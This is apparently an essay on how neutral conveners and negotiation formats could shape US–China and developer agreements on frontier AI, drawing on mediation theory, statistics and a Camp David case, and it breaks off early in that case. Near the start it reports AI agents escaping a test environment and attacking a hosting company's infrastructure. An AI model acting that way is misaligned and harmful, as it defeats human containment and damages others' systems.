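# Neutral conveners and negotiation formats for agreements on frontier AI

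## The parties, the possible agreements and the ways to organise talks

A convener calls parties together to negotiate and decides who attends, what they discuss and where they meet. Governments, churches and private foundations have convened talks on wars, weapons and pollution, and since 2023 some of them have also convened talks on frontier AI, the most capable general AI models. A neutral convener has no stake in which party gains, though the parties may believe otherwise. The format also matters, because two delegations in a closed room bargain differently from a hundred in a hall. These choices raise the questions of which arrangements produce agreements that the parties later keep, and what happens when one side thinks the convener favours the other.

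In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Over the following months, company heads, their employees and the American and Chinese governments argued in public about warnings, outside checks and limits on speed.

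### Who would take part

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are mostly American or Chinese. The American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* listed Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese companies with Beijing's backing.

Nvidia, the American chip supplier, belongs to neither group. It sells the processors on which developers train and run their models, so it has a direct interest in the expansion of AI infrastructure, as Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* pointed out. An agreement on incident warnings could work without Nvidia, but a cap on the computing power used for training would reduce its sales.

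The US and Chinese governments matter because their countries hold most of the world's computing capacity for AI. About three quarters is in the United States, 15 percent is in China and some 5 percent is in the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A deal between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover about nine tenths of the total. Middle powers such as the UK, the EU and Switzerland have far less to limit, but they want a say in standards that will apply to their own societies, and they are the obvious candidates to host talks. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and proposes a United Nations process that would put the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks at the centre of standard-setting.

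### What they could agree on, from easy to hard

Much of the 2026 debate started from two documents. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short request to the US government. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

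Of the possible agreements, a duty to report incidents demands the least. For example, two developers, one American and one Chinese, and their governments could agree that a developer whose AI agents break into computers outside their assigned test must tell the other three parties within a fixed number of hours. Nobody would have to slow down or open a laboratory, but a company would have to admit a failure to its rival. The American and Chinese governments had already taken some steps towards such an agreement by the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

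The next possible agreement is on shared testing methods. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, The Korea Times reported, but they have no common benchmark. This would soon cause a problem for the four parties in the example, because if their rule covers only "dangerous" models, each developer can choose a test that its own model passes.

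Letting outside evaluators work inside companies is a larger concession. Amodei wants a team from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, to have lasting, employee-like access so that it can check a company's safety practices and report incidents. His precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, credited the companies with letting evaluators in but found that they had stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Full access would presumably be harder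 to grant if the evaluators also had to satisfy a foreign government.

Pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable systems so that safety work can keep up, is the hardest item. Each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees asked Washington to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI took a similar position, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI.

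Amodei wants capabilities to advance more slowly now. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time over safeguards for outside evaluators to confirm them. Some of the coordination he wants needs government help because of antitrust law. Holland & Knight sketched one form this coordination could take, in which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws by itself at a given success rate must obtain specified safety certifications before continuing.

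In November Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a markedly stronger new model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the proposal helpful but the wait too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

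Others have proposed outright stops. Alaga and Schuett's earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing*, sets out a scheme for developers based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and halt dangerous advances. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, then said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. People who all favour "pacing" may therefore have quite different duties in mind, so a convener who gets them to endorse the term will have secured little agreement on what each party must do.

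### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the bluntest refusal, saying the industry should go "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*). He regards the choice between speed and safety as a false one, and said companies should never release a product before it is ready (TRT Haber, *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*). He does accept that a laboratory that feels it is losing control can slow or stop its own work without waiting for the government to step in, Tiền Phong reported. Huang has a clear commercial interest, but so does Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

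President Trump objects that a slower America would give China an advantage, and he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that American companies can use part of their lead to work on safety. Those restrictions might make pacing acceptable in Washington, but they also make it suspect in Beijing. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reported. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a plan for containment. In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington limits China's computing power.

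The AI writer Nathan Lambert raised a more technical objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, pacing would be hard to impose as a legal duty, because AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as control over when systems above a specified capability level may appear. Lambert still prefers pacing to a pause. Participants in the same discussion also considered product liability as an alternative, and the medical advances that an eighteen-month pause might delay. Amodei replies that companies should face liability in addition to regulation.

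Most of these objections don't apply to the incident-notice rule. A government that wants to win the AI race can still want to know within days if a rival's AI agents are operating out of control on the internet, and the Chinese ministry itself called for all parties to work together on AI.

### What a third party can do

Suppose that the four parties in the example accept the help of a Swiss official. If she provides only good offices, she hosts the talks or carries messages without giving her opinion on the rule. If she mediates, she may propose a deadline of 72 hours or draft the rule, but any party may refuse. If she arbitrates, the parties promise beforehand to accept her decision, so a 72-hour deadline would bind them. Arbitration is the least likely of these roles in talks on frontier AI because governments are reluctant to give up decisions about national security. A convener need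 not take on any of these roles and can just invite the parties and leave them to negotiate.

The official must also choose a format. In a bilateral session, two parties meet, with or without a third party present. The two governments could trade concessions quickly and privately, but they might agree on a deadline that their developers cannot meet. Four parties also make six possible pairs, and each pair could undo what another has agreed. A plenary brings all four together, usually to decide by consensus. Everyone who must carry out the rule can help shape it, but anyone can veto it, so the wording tends to weaken.

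Shuttle mediation keeps the parties apart while the mediator travels between them. It suits governments that do not want to be seen negotiating, or companies whose engineers cannot legally talk to each other. Its weakness is that each party knows the other's position only as the mediator reports it.

Any of these formats can use a single negotiating text. The Swiss official writes a draft, asks every party what is wrong with it, revises it and repeats the process until she can improve it no further. Without a single text, the American and Chinese sides would each table a draft and defend it. The shared draft means that nobody has to concede to a rival's document, but the official decides what the first version contains and whose criticism to include in the next.

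Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track 2, takes place among people who do not formally represent a government or company, such as retired officials and university researchers. They cannot commit anyone to an agreement, but they could work out what counts as an "incident" long before anyone with authority would discuss it.

### Two reasons why bargaining fails

The private information problem arises when each side knows things about its own strength or intentions that the other cannot check. Suppose the American developer demands a deadline of a week but can accept anything from 48 hours up, while the Chinese developer insists on 24 hours but can accept up to 96. Any deadline between 48 and 96 hours would suit both, but they may still fail to agree, because each expects that if it reveals its true limit first, the other will push it to that limit.

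A convener can do much to solve this problem by having each developer tell her its limit in confidence. She sees that the limits overlap and proposes 72 hours without disclosing either figure. This works only if the developers answer honestly, and a developer may exaggerate to her just as it did in direct talks. The parties must also believe what she tells them, and research on mediator bias starts from this condition.

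The commitment problem remains even when everybody knows everything. A side cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement later, when keeping it may have become expensive. Suppose the American developer signs the 72-hour rule and has an incident a year afterwards, a week before a major release. Write *c* for the cost of giving notice, *L* for what the developer loses if the others find out that it kept silent, and *p* for the chance that they do. A developer that looks only at its own costs gives notice when

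*c* < *p* × *L*.

In a hypothetical example, giving notice costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales, while being caught staying silent costs $200 million in penalties and lost cooperation. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, silence has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer stays silent. Giving notice becomes cheaper only when that chance rises above 25 percent. The other parties can do this calculation before they sign, and may refuse to sign because of it.

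A host who supplies only a room and a draft changes none of the three quantities. Evaluators inside the company could raise *p*, which is why Amodei treats them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. A convener able to reward or punish the parties could raise *L* or offset *c*, but few conveners have much leverage over either Washington or Beijing. A convener can also stay on after the signing to collect reports and publish breaches, but this requires years of access and money, along with the parties' continued consent.

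The problem is worse for pacing agreements, because a company or country that secretly continues development may gain a lead that no later penalty can reverse. Scher and colleagues include verification in their proposed agreement because they expect the parties to distrust each other. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. If so, even skilful mediation could produce a pacing agreement that neither the US nor China has good reason to trust.

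### Two kinds of partiality

Complaints that a convener is "biased" conflate two different preferences. A convener is partial towards a party if it wants one side to do better than another. If the US government convened the talks on incident notices, the Chinese developer would expect it to favour the American developer. A convener is partial towards an outcome if it wants a particular result, whichever side that favours. A foundation that works to reduce AI risk might press for notice within 24 hours without favouring either company.

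In practice the parties may not see the difference. If the American developer runs far more agents and has ten times as many incidents as its Chinese rival, a 24-hour rule will burden it ten times as often, and the foundation will seem to favour China. Moving the talks to a broader body does not remove the difficulty. The Toda Peace Institute wants the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to lie with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. This might reassure Beijing that Washington does not control the body, but a government that rejects all restrictions would still face a convener committed to them.

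### Questions to put to each negotiation

Six questions make it possible to compare talks as unlike as a peace conference and a meeting of AI companies:

1. Who convened the talks, and what did the convener want from them?
2. Who was admitted, and did anyone whose cooperation the agreement needed stay outside?
3. Who held the text: the convener, a chair, or the parties with their rival drafts?
4. What leverage did the convener have, and did it last beyond the signing?
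5. What did the parties agree to do, in terms specific enough for someone to notice a breach?
6. Did the agreement hold once keeping it became costly for one of them?

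## Whether a mediator must be impartial: models and statistics

Diplomats have long assumed that a mediator must be impartial. The political scientist Oran Young made impartiality part of his account of mediation in 1967. Saadia Touval disagreed in 1975, and he and William Zartman later described mediation as power politics, in which mediators have interests of their own and use leverage to extract concessions. Thomas Princen offered a compromise in 1992, arguing that powerful mediators can be biased but weak ones should be neutral. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, disputed the claim about weak mediators, which almost everyone accepted. He argued that even a mediator who can offer only information must favour the party she is advising, because otherwise that party will not believe her.

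### The peacemaker's credibility problem

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade the Argentine government to withdraw. He sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight if the talks failed. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig's warning was true, but the mediation failed. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where Slobodan Milošević was holding out against NATO's bombing over Kosovo. The Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals.

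Kydd explains the difference by what each messenger wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to leave the islands, so he had reason to say that Britain would fight whether or not he believed it. Russia was on Serbia's side and would have told Milošević if it had thought NATO was bluffing, so he could believe the Russians when they said it was not. Kydd himself cites an article by Andrew Stigler that disputes this account of Kosovo, denying both that Russia still sided with Milošević and that the threat of invasion mattered much.

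The more surprising claim is that a mediator who favours neither side and only wants to prevent a war also gains by telling each party that the other will fight. A worried party offers more, and the other side is more likely to accept a larger offer. Since she would give this warning whether or not it was true, the parties learn nothing from it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that it affects the outcome only if it changes what the listener believes.

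### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers and a simpler set-up than Kydd's. Two parties, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses it, they fight. War is worth 0.4 to A. It is worth 0.2 to B if B is weak and 0.4 if B is resolute. B knows its own type, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.7. B accepts any offer at least as good as war.

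A has two sensible choices. An offer of 0.4 satisfies either type of B and leaves A with a certain 0.6. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only a weak B, so A keeps 0.8 if B is weak and has to fight if B is resolute. On average the low offer brings A

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

A offers 0.2 because 0.68 is more than 0.6. War follows whenever B is resolute, which is 30 percent of the time. With these payoffs, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than resolute.

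Suppose a mediator has her own private assessment of B, perhaps from intelligence reports, which is right 90 percent of the time. She judges B weak in 66 percent of all cases, made up of 63 percent in which B is weak and 3 percent in which B is resolute. She judges B resolute in the other 34 percent, made up of 27 percent in which B is resolute and 7 percent in which B is weak.

Suppose that A could see the mediator's reading. If the mediator reads B as "weak", the chance that B is weak rises to about 95 percent (0.63 / 0.66), and A offers 0.2. If she reads B as "resolute", that chance falls to about 21 percent (0.07 / 0.34), and A offers 0.4. War would break out only when the mediator mistook a resolute B for a weak one, which happens 3 percent of the time.

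A cannot see the reading and has to rely on what she says. Suppose she cares only about peace and A believes her. If she says "resolute", A offers 0.4 and there is no war. If she says "weak", A offers 0.2 and there is some risk of war, about 5 percent even when her reading really is "weak". She therefore says "resolute" whatever the reading. A can work this out, so it ignores her and offers 0.2 as before, and war still follows 30 percent of the time. If A could rely on her to report the reading honestly, the risk would fall to 3 percent.

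A mediator who shares A's interests, by contrast, does better by being honest. When she judges B weak, A gets 0.78 on average if she tells the truth and 0.6 if she lies. When she judges B resolute, A gets 0.6 if she tells the truth and 0.48 if she lies. A can therefore believe her, which lowers the risk of war to 3 percent and raises A's expected payoff from 0.68 to 0.72. B is no worse off, since a resolute B gets 0.4 either way and a weak B gets 0.4 instead of 0.2 whenever the mediator mistakes it for resolute.

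Favouring A is not enough if the mediator dreads war too much. Give her A's interests and an additional loss of *m* if war breaks out. When she reads B as weak, honesty gains A about 0.18 but adds a 4.5 percent risk of war, so she tells the truth only if

0.18 > 0.045 × *m*,

which means that *m* must be below 4. If war would cost her more than four times the value of the whole prize, she goes back to saying "resolute" every time. Kydd finds a lower limit of this kind on useful bias, and also an upper one. A mediator who wanted A to stand firm even when A, knowing the facts, would rather concede would have no credibility either.

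### What kind of partiality helps

Kydd's peace-seeking mediator is neutral between the parties, but she wants them to agree, and this ruins her credibility. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, point out that a mediator who knew B's type and cared neither about the division nor about war could be honest, since she would have nothing to gain by lying. Few people that indifferent would take the job. A foundation that works to reduce AI risk isn't indifferent, so American developers might discount its warning that China will walk out unless they concede something.

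If Kydd is right, a biased mediator helps by winning concessions from the side it favors. Britain, a close American ally, could credibly tell Washington that Beijing was ready to abandon the talks, but Beijing would have little reason to believe a British warning about Washington. Kydd cites some support from Christopher Gelpi's work on crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the state that started the crisis did worse when the mediator was its ally. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which could reward or punish their allies as well as inform them, so their power may explain the result. The same is true of the Camp David talks of 1978 and 2000, which were led by a powerful mediator close to one side.

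Mediators who meet Kydd's conditions are also rare. The ideal mediator is close to A but knows something about B that A does not. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge well whether Britain would fight, but it also gave Argentina a reason to disregard him.

### Whether the other side will keep its word

Kydd reached a nearly opposite conclusion when he modeled trust instead of resolve. In *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), each party chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A trustworthy party prefers to cooperate if the other side does, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit the other side's cooperation. The mediator has some evidence of each party's past behavior and privately tells each whether to trust the other.

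Another hypothetical example shows which mediators will be honest. Suppose that the mediator gains 1 if both sides cooperate, gets 0 if neither does, and loses 2 if one side exploits the other. She has to advise A about B, and A will follow her advice. If B keeps its word with probability *q*, vouching for B is worth

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−2) = 3*q* − 2

to her, while a warning, after which neither side cooperates, is worth 0. She vouches for B only when *q* is above two thirds, so her word tells A something. If she lost nothing when B cheated, vouching would be worth *q*, which is never below 0, and she would recommend B whatever she knew. A mediator who was pleased to see B take advantage of A would do the same.

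Kydd calls the necessary preference exploitation aversion, meaning that the mediator would rather see no deal than see either side cheat the other. In a peace negotiation, a mediator can have this preference because she truly wants a moderate settlement, as long as she does not fear a return to war so much that she would say anything to prevent it. When George Mitchell began mediating in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people there. Kydd observes that if this meant Mitchell had no view on the issues and only wanted the conflict to end, he would have had no credibility as a trust builder.

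In a single negotiation, this kind of mediator cannot work if she is biased. If she favours A, she can honestly warn A about B, but she will always urge B to trust A. If she mediates repeatedly, however, even a moderately biased mediator may be honest, provided that parties stop using any mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats and that she values future work enough. Kydd's commercial precedent is the private judge at medieval trade fairs, who kept a record of merchants accused of wrongdoing and could tell a trader whether a prospective partner had honoured his contracts. He also cites Wehr and Lederach, who found that parties to conflicts in Central America trusted mediators from their own communities, even somewhat partial ones, partly because those mediators would still be there after the negotiation. But concern for her reputation will not keep a mediator honest if she gains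 enough from her favourite's cheating.

The two models are compatible because they deal with different messages. A party can believe a mediator who favours it when the message is that its opponent will fight. It will believe that its opponent will keep a promise only if the mediator would hate to see it cheated, so a mediator who hopes to convince both sides must feel this way about both. Whether developers sign a rule on incident notices probably depends more on trust than on resolve, because each will ask whether the other would report an embarrassing failure. Kydd's work on trust therefore favours a convener whom neither side suspects of wanting the other to hide failures without consequence.

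That work does not solve the whole commitment problem, because the mediator can tell a party only what kind of partner it has at signing.

### Where the mediator gets her information

In both of Kydd's models, the mediator has her information from the start. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if she has to get it from the parties. In the example of A and B, a mediator with no intelligence reports would have to ask B whether it is resolute. If A will act on her report, a weak B gets 0.2 by telling the truth and 0.4 by lying, so it lies and she has nothing useful to pass on. B could tell the truth without losing by it only if A did not believe the mediator.

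Fey and Ramsay study bargaining in which each side may be unsure of the other's cost of fighting and can always reject a settlement and fight. They prove that a mediator can bring about exactly the outcomes that the parties could reach by talking to each other. The result doesn't depend on the mediator's preferences, on how often she travels between the parties or on whether she keeps their messages private.

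One half of the proof is easy, because parties with a mediator can ignore the mediator and achieve whatever they could achieve alone. For the other half, Fey and Ramsay take any mediated outcome and design direct talks that reproduce it. Each side announces its cost of fighting and a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers together replace any chance element in the mediator's recommendations, and neither side can rig the result because it does not control the other's number. If either side then departs from the action that the announcements require, both reject the deal and fight, so neither gains by departing. Each side still has reason to be honest about its cost, because honesty leads to the same outcomes as it did with the mediator.

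Mediators can still help if the theorem holds, because it compares only the outcomes that are possible with and without one. Parties left alone may not reach the better outcomes, and some cannot easily meet at all. Fey and Ramsay mention the United States and Iran, which do not host each other's embassies, and the Oslo talks, where Norway gave the Israeli government political cover when direct negotiation with the Palestinians faced strong opposition at home.

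The kind of uncertainty also matters. Fey and Ramsay note that Hörner, Morelli and Squintani found different results when they studied uncertainty about which side would win a war. A's gain from fighting then depends on B's strength, so a strong A that learned for certain that B was weak might refuse an even split. A mediator who has heard both sides in confidence can propose the split without revealing what B told her. She needs no leverage to do this, but both sides must trust her to be discreet.

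The mediator may also have to let talks fail. Otherwise a weak party could claim to be strong without risk. Kydd had already objected that the mediator in earlier models of this type is really an automaton. A human mediator who wanted peace, and who had learned enough from the parties to prevent a war, would not deliberately allow one to keep future parties honest.

Both arguments apply to the Swiss official who asks two developers in confidence for their limits on a reporting deadline. Those limits depend on each developer's own costs, so if Fey and Ramsay's reasoning carries over, she can achieve nothing that the developers could not in principle achieve by talking directly. The size of one developer's technical lead, by contrast, affects what both would gain by continuing without an agreement. A convener who knew the size of the lead and kept it confidential might obtain an agreement on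 pacing that full disclosure would prevent.

Mediators can avoid the problem if they have information that does not come from the parties. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates took intelligence and the results of war games to the leaders of India and Pakistan, to show them that neither country would benefit from a war. Fey and Ramsay regard this as a model case. They also quote Kyle Beardsley, who doubts that many mediators have better intelligence than the combatants and are willing to share it.

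### What the statistical studies find

The statistical evidence on bias is mixed. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) combined a formal model with quantitative analysis and concluded that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. It also found that mediation aimed at the parties' lack of information was highly effective, and that mediation did better than other forms of intervention, including coercive ones. A 2002 study by Patrick Regan, cited by Kydd, found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, but it covered a broader category of interventions than mediation. *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars* (Regan and Aydin 2005) later argued that earlier studies had misjudged outside intervention because they left out diplomacy. When diplomacy was included, mediation had a "dramatic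 effect" on the expected duration of civil wars.

Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem on SHERFACS, the data set Rauchhaus had used. It covers 688 crises that began between 1937 and 1984 and divides each into phases according to the risk of fighting. William Dixon had found in 1996 that mediation promoted peaceful settlement in these disputes. Fey and Ramsay split his category of mediation in two. "Information mediation" meant acting as a go-between before any third party had done independent fact-finding. The other category combined arbitration with conciliation, which in SHERFACS means causing negotiations to happen. They then compared phases within the same dispute to see whether it was more likely to end in those when a third party did these things. This left 1,008 phases to analyse.

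The table gives their estimates for four kinds of third-party activity. The last two columns show the same estimates as changes in the odds that a dispute would end.

| Activity | Estimate (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, including good offices | 1.05 (0.39) | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.1 |
| Information mediation | 0.39 (0.46) | 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Arbitration or conciliation | 0.68 (0.33) | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
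| Intervention, including peacekeeping and embargoes | 1.19 (0.49) | 3.3 | 1.3 to 8.6 |

Fey and Ramsay conclude that information mediation has no effect, but their data don't establish this, because the true effect could be anything from a 40 percent cut in the odds of a dispute ending to more than a threefold increase. This range overlaps heavily with the one for arbitration and conciliation, and the data are too limited to separate the two categories. The result for communication is more interesting for a convener. This category includes good offices in the narrow sense of providing a meeting place or support materials, and in phases with this kind of help the odds of the dispute ending were almost three times as high.

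Burcu Savun's 2008 study, which Fey and Ramsay summarise, comes closer to measuring what a mediator knows. Savun estimated each mediator's information from its diplomatic representation in the parties' territories, its trade with them and its alliances. The predicted chance of success was 1.4 percent for a mediator with no information by this measure, 6 percent at a low level, 18.2 percent at a medium level and 39.7 percent at a high level. But an ally or trading partner can also offer rewards and make threats, and may well prefer one side, so these figures may partly reflect leverage and partiality.

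In an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 undergraduates at the University of Maryland played out a crisis modelled on the 1981 border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs negotiated alone, some had a mediator who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had a mediator who could also change the payoffs, for example through aid or sanctions. Pairs with either kind of mediator were more likely to agree than pairs without one, but only mediators who could change the payoffs improved the players' results and affected the length of the crisis. Fey and Ramsay count this experiment in their favour. But the higher rate of agreement with a mediator who could not change the payoffs seems to conflict with the claim that such a mediator adds nothing, unless she was helping players find agreements they could have reached alone.

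Several studies compare mediators by what they do rather than whom they favour. Fey and Ramsay report that Beardsley and colleagues (2006) and two papers by David Quinn and colleagues found that mediators who only help the parties communicate resolve no more conflicts than the parties do alone. In violent ethnic crises within African states, Quinn and colleagues found that compromise was less likely with a mediator who only facilitated communication than with no mediator. This is discouraging for conveners with little power, though crises that attract a facilitator may differ from those the parties manage alone.

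### Why the studies disagree

Researchers mean different things by "biased". For Kydd, a mediator is biased if she ranks the possible settlements as one party does, and unbiased if she doesn't care which one they choose. Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral if her preferred result lies between the two settlements under negotiation. A mediator who wants a compromise is therefore neutral for Rauchhaus, although she is not indifferent. Smith and Stam (2003) define a mediator as biased towards a party if she wants that party's favourite result and does not care about the cost of war. They find that such a mediator is not credible about how powerful the parties are. Kydd, who sets out these differences, notes that in all three models a mediator who wants only to avoid war and has no view on the terms is ineffective.

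Statistical studies cannot observe these preferences directly, so researchers rely on signs such as alliances or membership of the same bloc. These signs do not distinguish an ally that wants its partner to win from one that wants its partner to compromise. Ties to one side also differ from ties to both. Kydd cites a study of 364 mediation efforts after 1945 in which Bercovitch and Houston found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to do better. They attributed this to bonds that the parties and the mediator shared. *Mediating International Conflicts* (Bercovitch and Lee, 2003) treats membership of a common bloc and trust in the mediator as separate influences on whether forceful mediation works. This distinction seems wise because a party may trust a mediator from outside its bloc or distrust one from within it.

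The results also depend on how success is measured. Dixon counted partial agreements and disputes that faded away as peaceful settlements. When Fey and Ramsay used the same statistical method but counted only disputes that ended, the effect of mediation was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they compared phases within the same dispute. Neither measure shows how long the peace lasted. Kydd's 2003 model also stops at the agreement, which he acknowledges may reduce violence only temporarily. Most of this research therefore helps explain how parties reach agreements, much more than whether they keep them.

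Selection is the hardest problem to fix. Nobody assigns mediators to disputes at random, so a mediator's record depends partly on which disputes she gets. Suppose that neutral mediators settle 60 percent of easy disputes and 20 percent of hard ones, while powerful, partial mediators settle 70 percent and 30 percent. The partial mediators are better at both. But if the neutral mediators handle 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, and the partial mediators handle 20 easy and 80 hard, the neutral mediators settle 52 out of 100 and the partial ones settle 38. A researcher who could not tell easy disputes from hard ones would conclude that neutrality worked better.

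Researchers could also make the opposite error and mistake the effect of a mediator's power for a benefit of her bias. A party can usually refuse a mediator who favours its opponent, and will probably accept her only if she brings something else, such as money or security guarantees. The biased mediators in the data may therefore be unusually powerful.

Bercovitch and Schneider (2000), in *Who Mediates?*, studied who receives mandates to mediate in the first place. Savun's results suggest that this selection matters a great deal, since the predicted chance that mediation happened was 0.6 percent for potential mediators without information and 55.9 percent for those with a high level of it. Savun estimated the occurrence and success of mediation together to correct for selection. Such a correction is most convincing when the researcher can identify something that affects whether mediation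 happens but not whether it works. This is hard to find because the diplomatic and economic ties that make a state acceptable as a mediator may also help it succeed.

Fey and Ramsay's comparison within disputes controls for differences between disputes that stay constant, such as geography or a long history of hostility, but not for differences in timing. Two governments may ask a third to host them when both have already decided to settle, in which case the host would get credit for their decision. This could explain the high estimate for good offices in particular.

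Research on peacekeeping has the same problem. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, examined where peacekeepers went after civil wars and tried to control for the conditions that made peace easier or harder to maintain. She found that peacekeeping made an important contribution to the stability of peace. That outcome is closer to the durability that matters here, but unlike most mediators, peacekeepers stay after the agreement.

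### From wars to companies and AI

These studies cover armed conflicts and international crises, and the experiment simulated one, so none of the percentages can be used to forecast talks between AI developers. The reasoning may still apply where its assumptions fit.

Kydd assumes that the parties are worse off if talks fail. If talks on AI fail, development goes on much as before, and the harm may come later or not at all. Jensen Huang, who wants the industry to move as fast as possible, would be unlikely to make a concession because a mediator warned him that the talks might collapse. Such a warning matters more in talks about incident notices, because a government that wants to hear about a rival's runaway agents loses something if there is no agreement.

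Fey and Ramsay's condition is easier to meet in AI than in many wars. Outsiders cannot directly observe a leader's willingness to fight, but they can examine evidence of a model's capabilities and a company's safety practices. Evaluators who work inside a developer could give a convener information that does not depend on the developer's honesty. A convener with only a building and a good reputation would lack this information, as would many mediators without power over the parties, a group that includes Algeria and the Holy See. Haig's difficulty could return, however. The evaluators who know most about an American developer will probably be those who have worked with it longest, and a Chinese official might discount their assurances for that reason.

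Companies also deal with one another more often than states make peace, so they more closely resemble the merchants at the medieval fairs. If developers report incidents several times a year, a convener who vouches for a company that conceals one will soon lose credibility, which gives her reason to be careful. A pacing agreement gives the parties fewer chances to learn whether the convener is reliable, and replacing her after one secret advance would not help the side that had trusted her.

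Fey and Ramsay's theorem also requires that every party can reject the settlement and still get at least what it would have got by fighting. Two governments negotiating with each other are in roughly this position. A developer negotiating with its own government may not be, because the government can pass a law, withhold a contract or restrict exports if the developer says no.

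## Camp David in 1978 and 2000: a powerful mediator close to one side

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, mediating between Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Egyptian President Anwar Sadat. Begin and Sadat signed two framework agreements, and their countries signed a peace treaty six months later. In July 2000 President Bill Clinton hosted two weeks of talks there between Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak and Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, but they did not reach an agreement. The United States was Israel's most important ally both times, so its closeness to Israel cannot by itself explain why the results differed.

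In 1978 Egypt wanted back the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in the 1967 war and where it had since built airfields and civilian settlements. Sadat also wanted Israel to leave the West Bank and Gaza, where Palestinians lived under Israeli military rule. Historians rely heavily on Carter's diary and memoirs because American officials left almost no notes of the meetings he held himself, as the U.S. State Department's *Foreword* to the official documents explains.

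### Thirteen days in September 1978

Before the 1978 summit, Israeli and Egyptian diplomats had met dozens of times with American help, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Conversation between Israeli Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan* (2018). In August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took three officials to an estate in Virginia to plan the summit. Carter thought their briefing books aimed too low. In a diary entry quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, he wrote that he wanted to settle as many problems as possible instead of issuing a declaration of principles.

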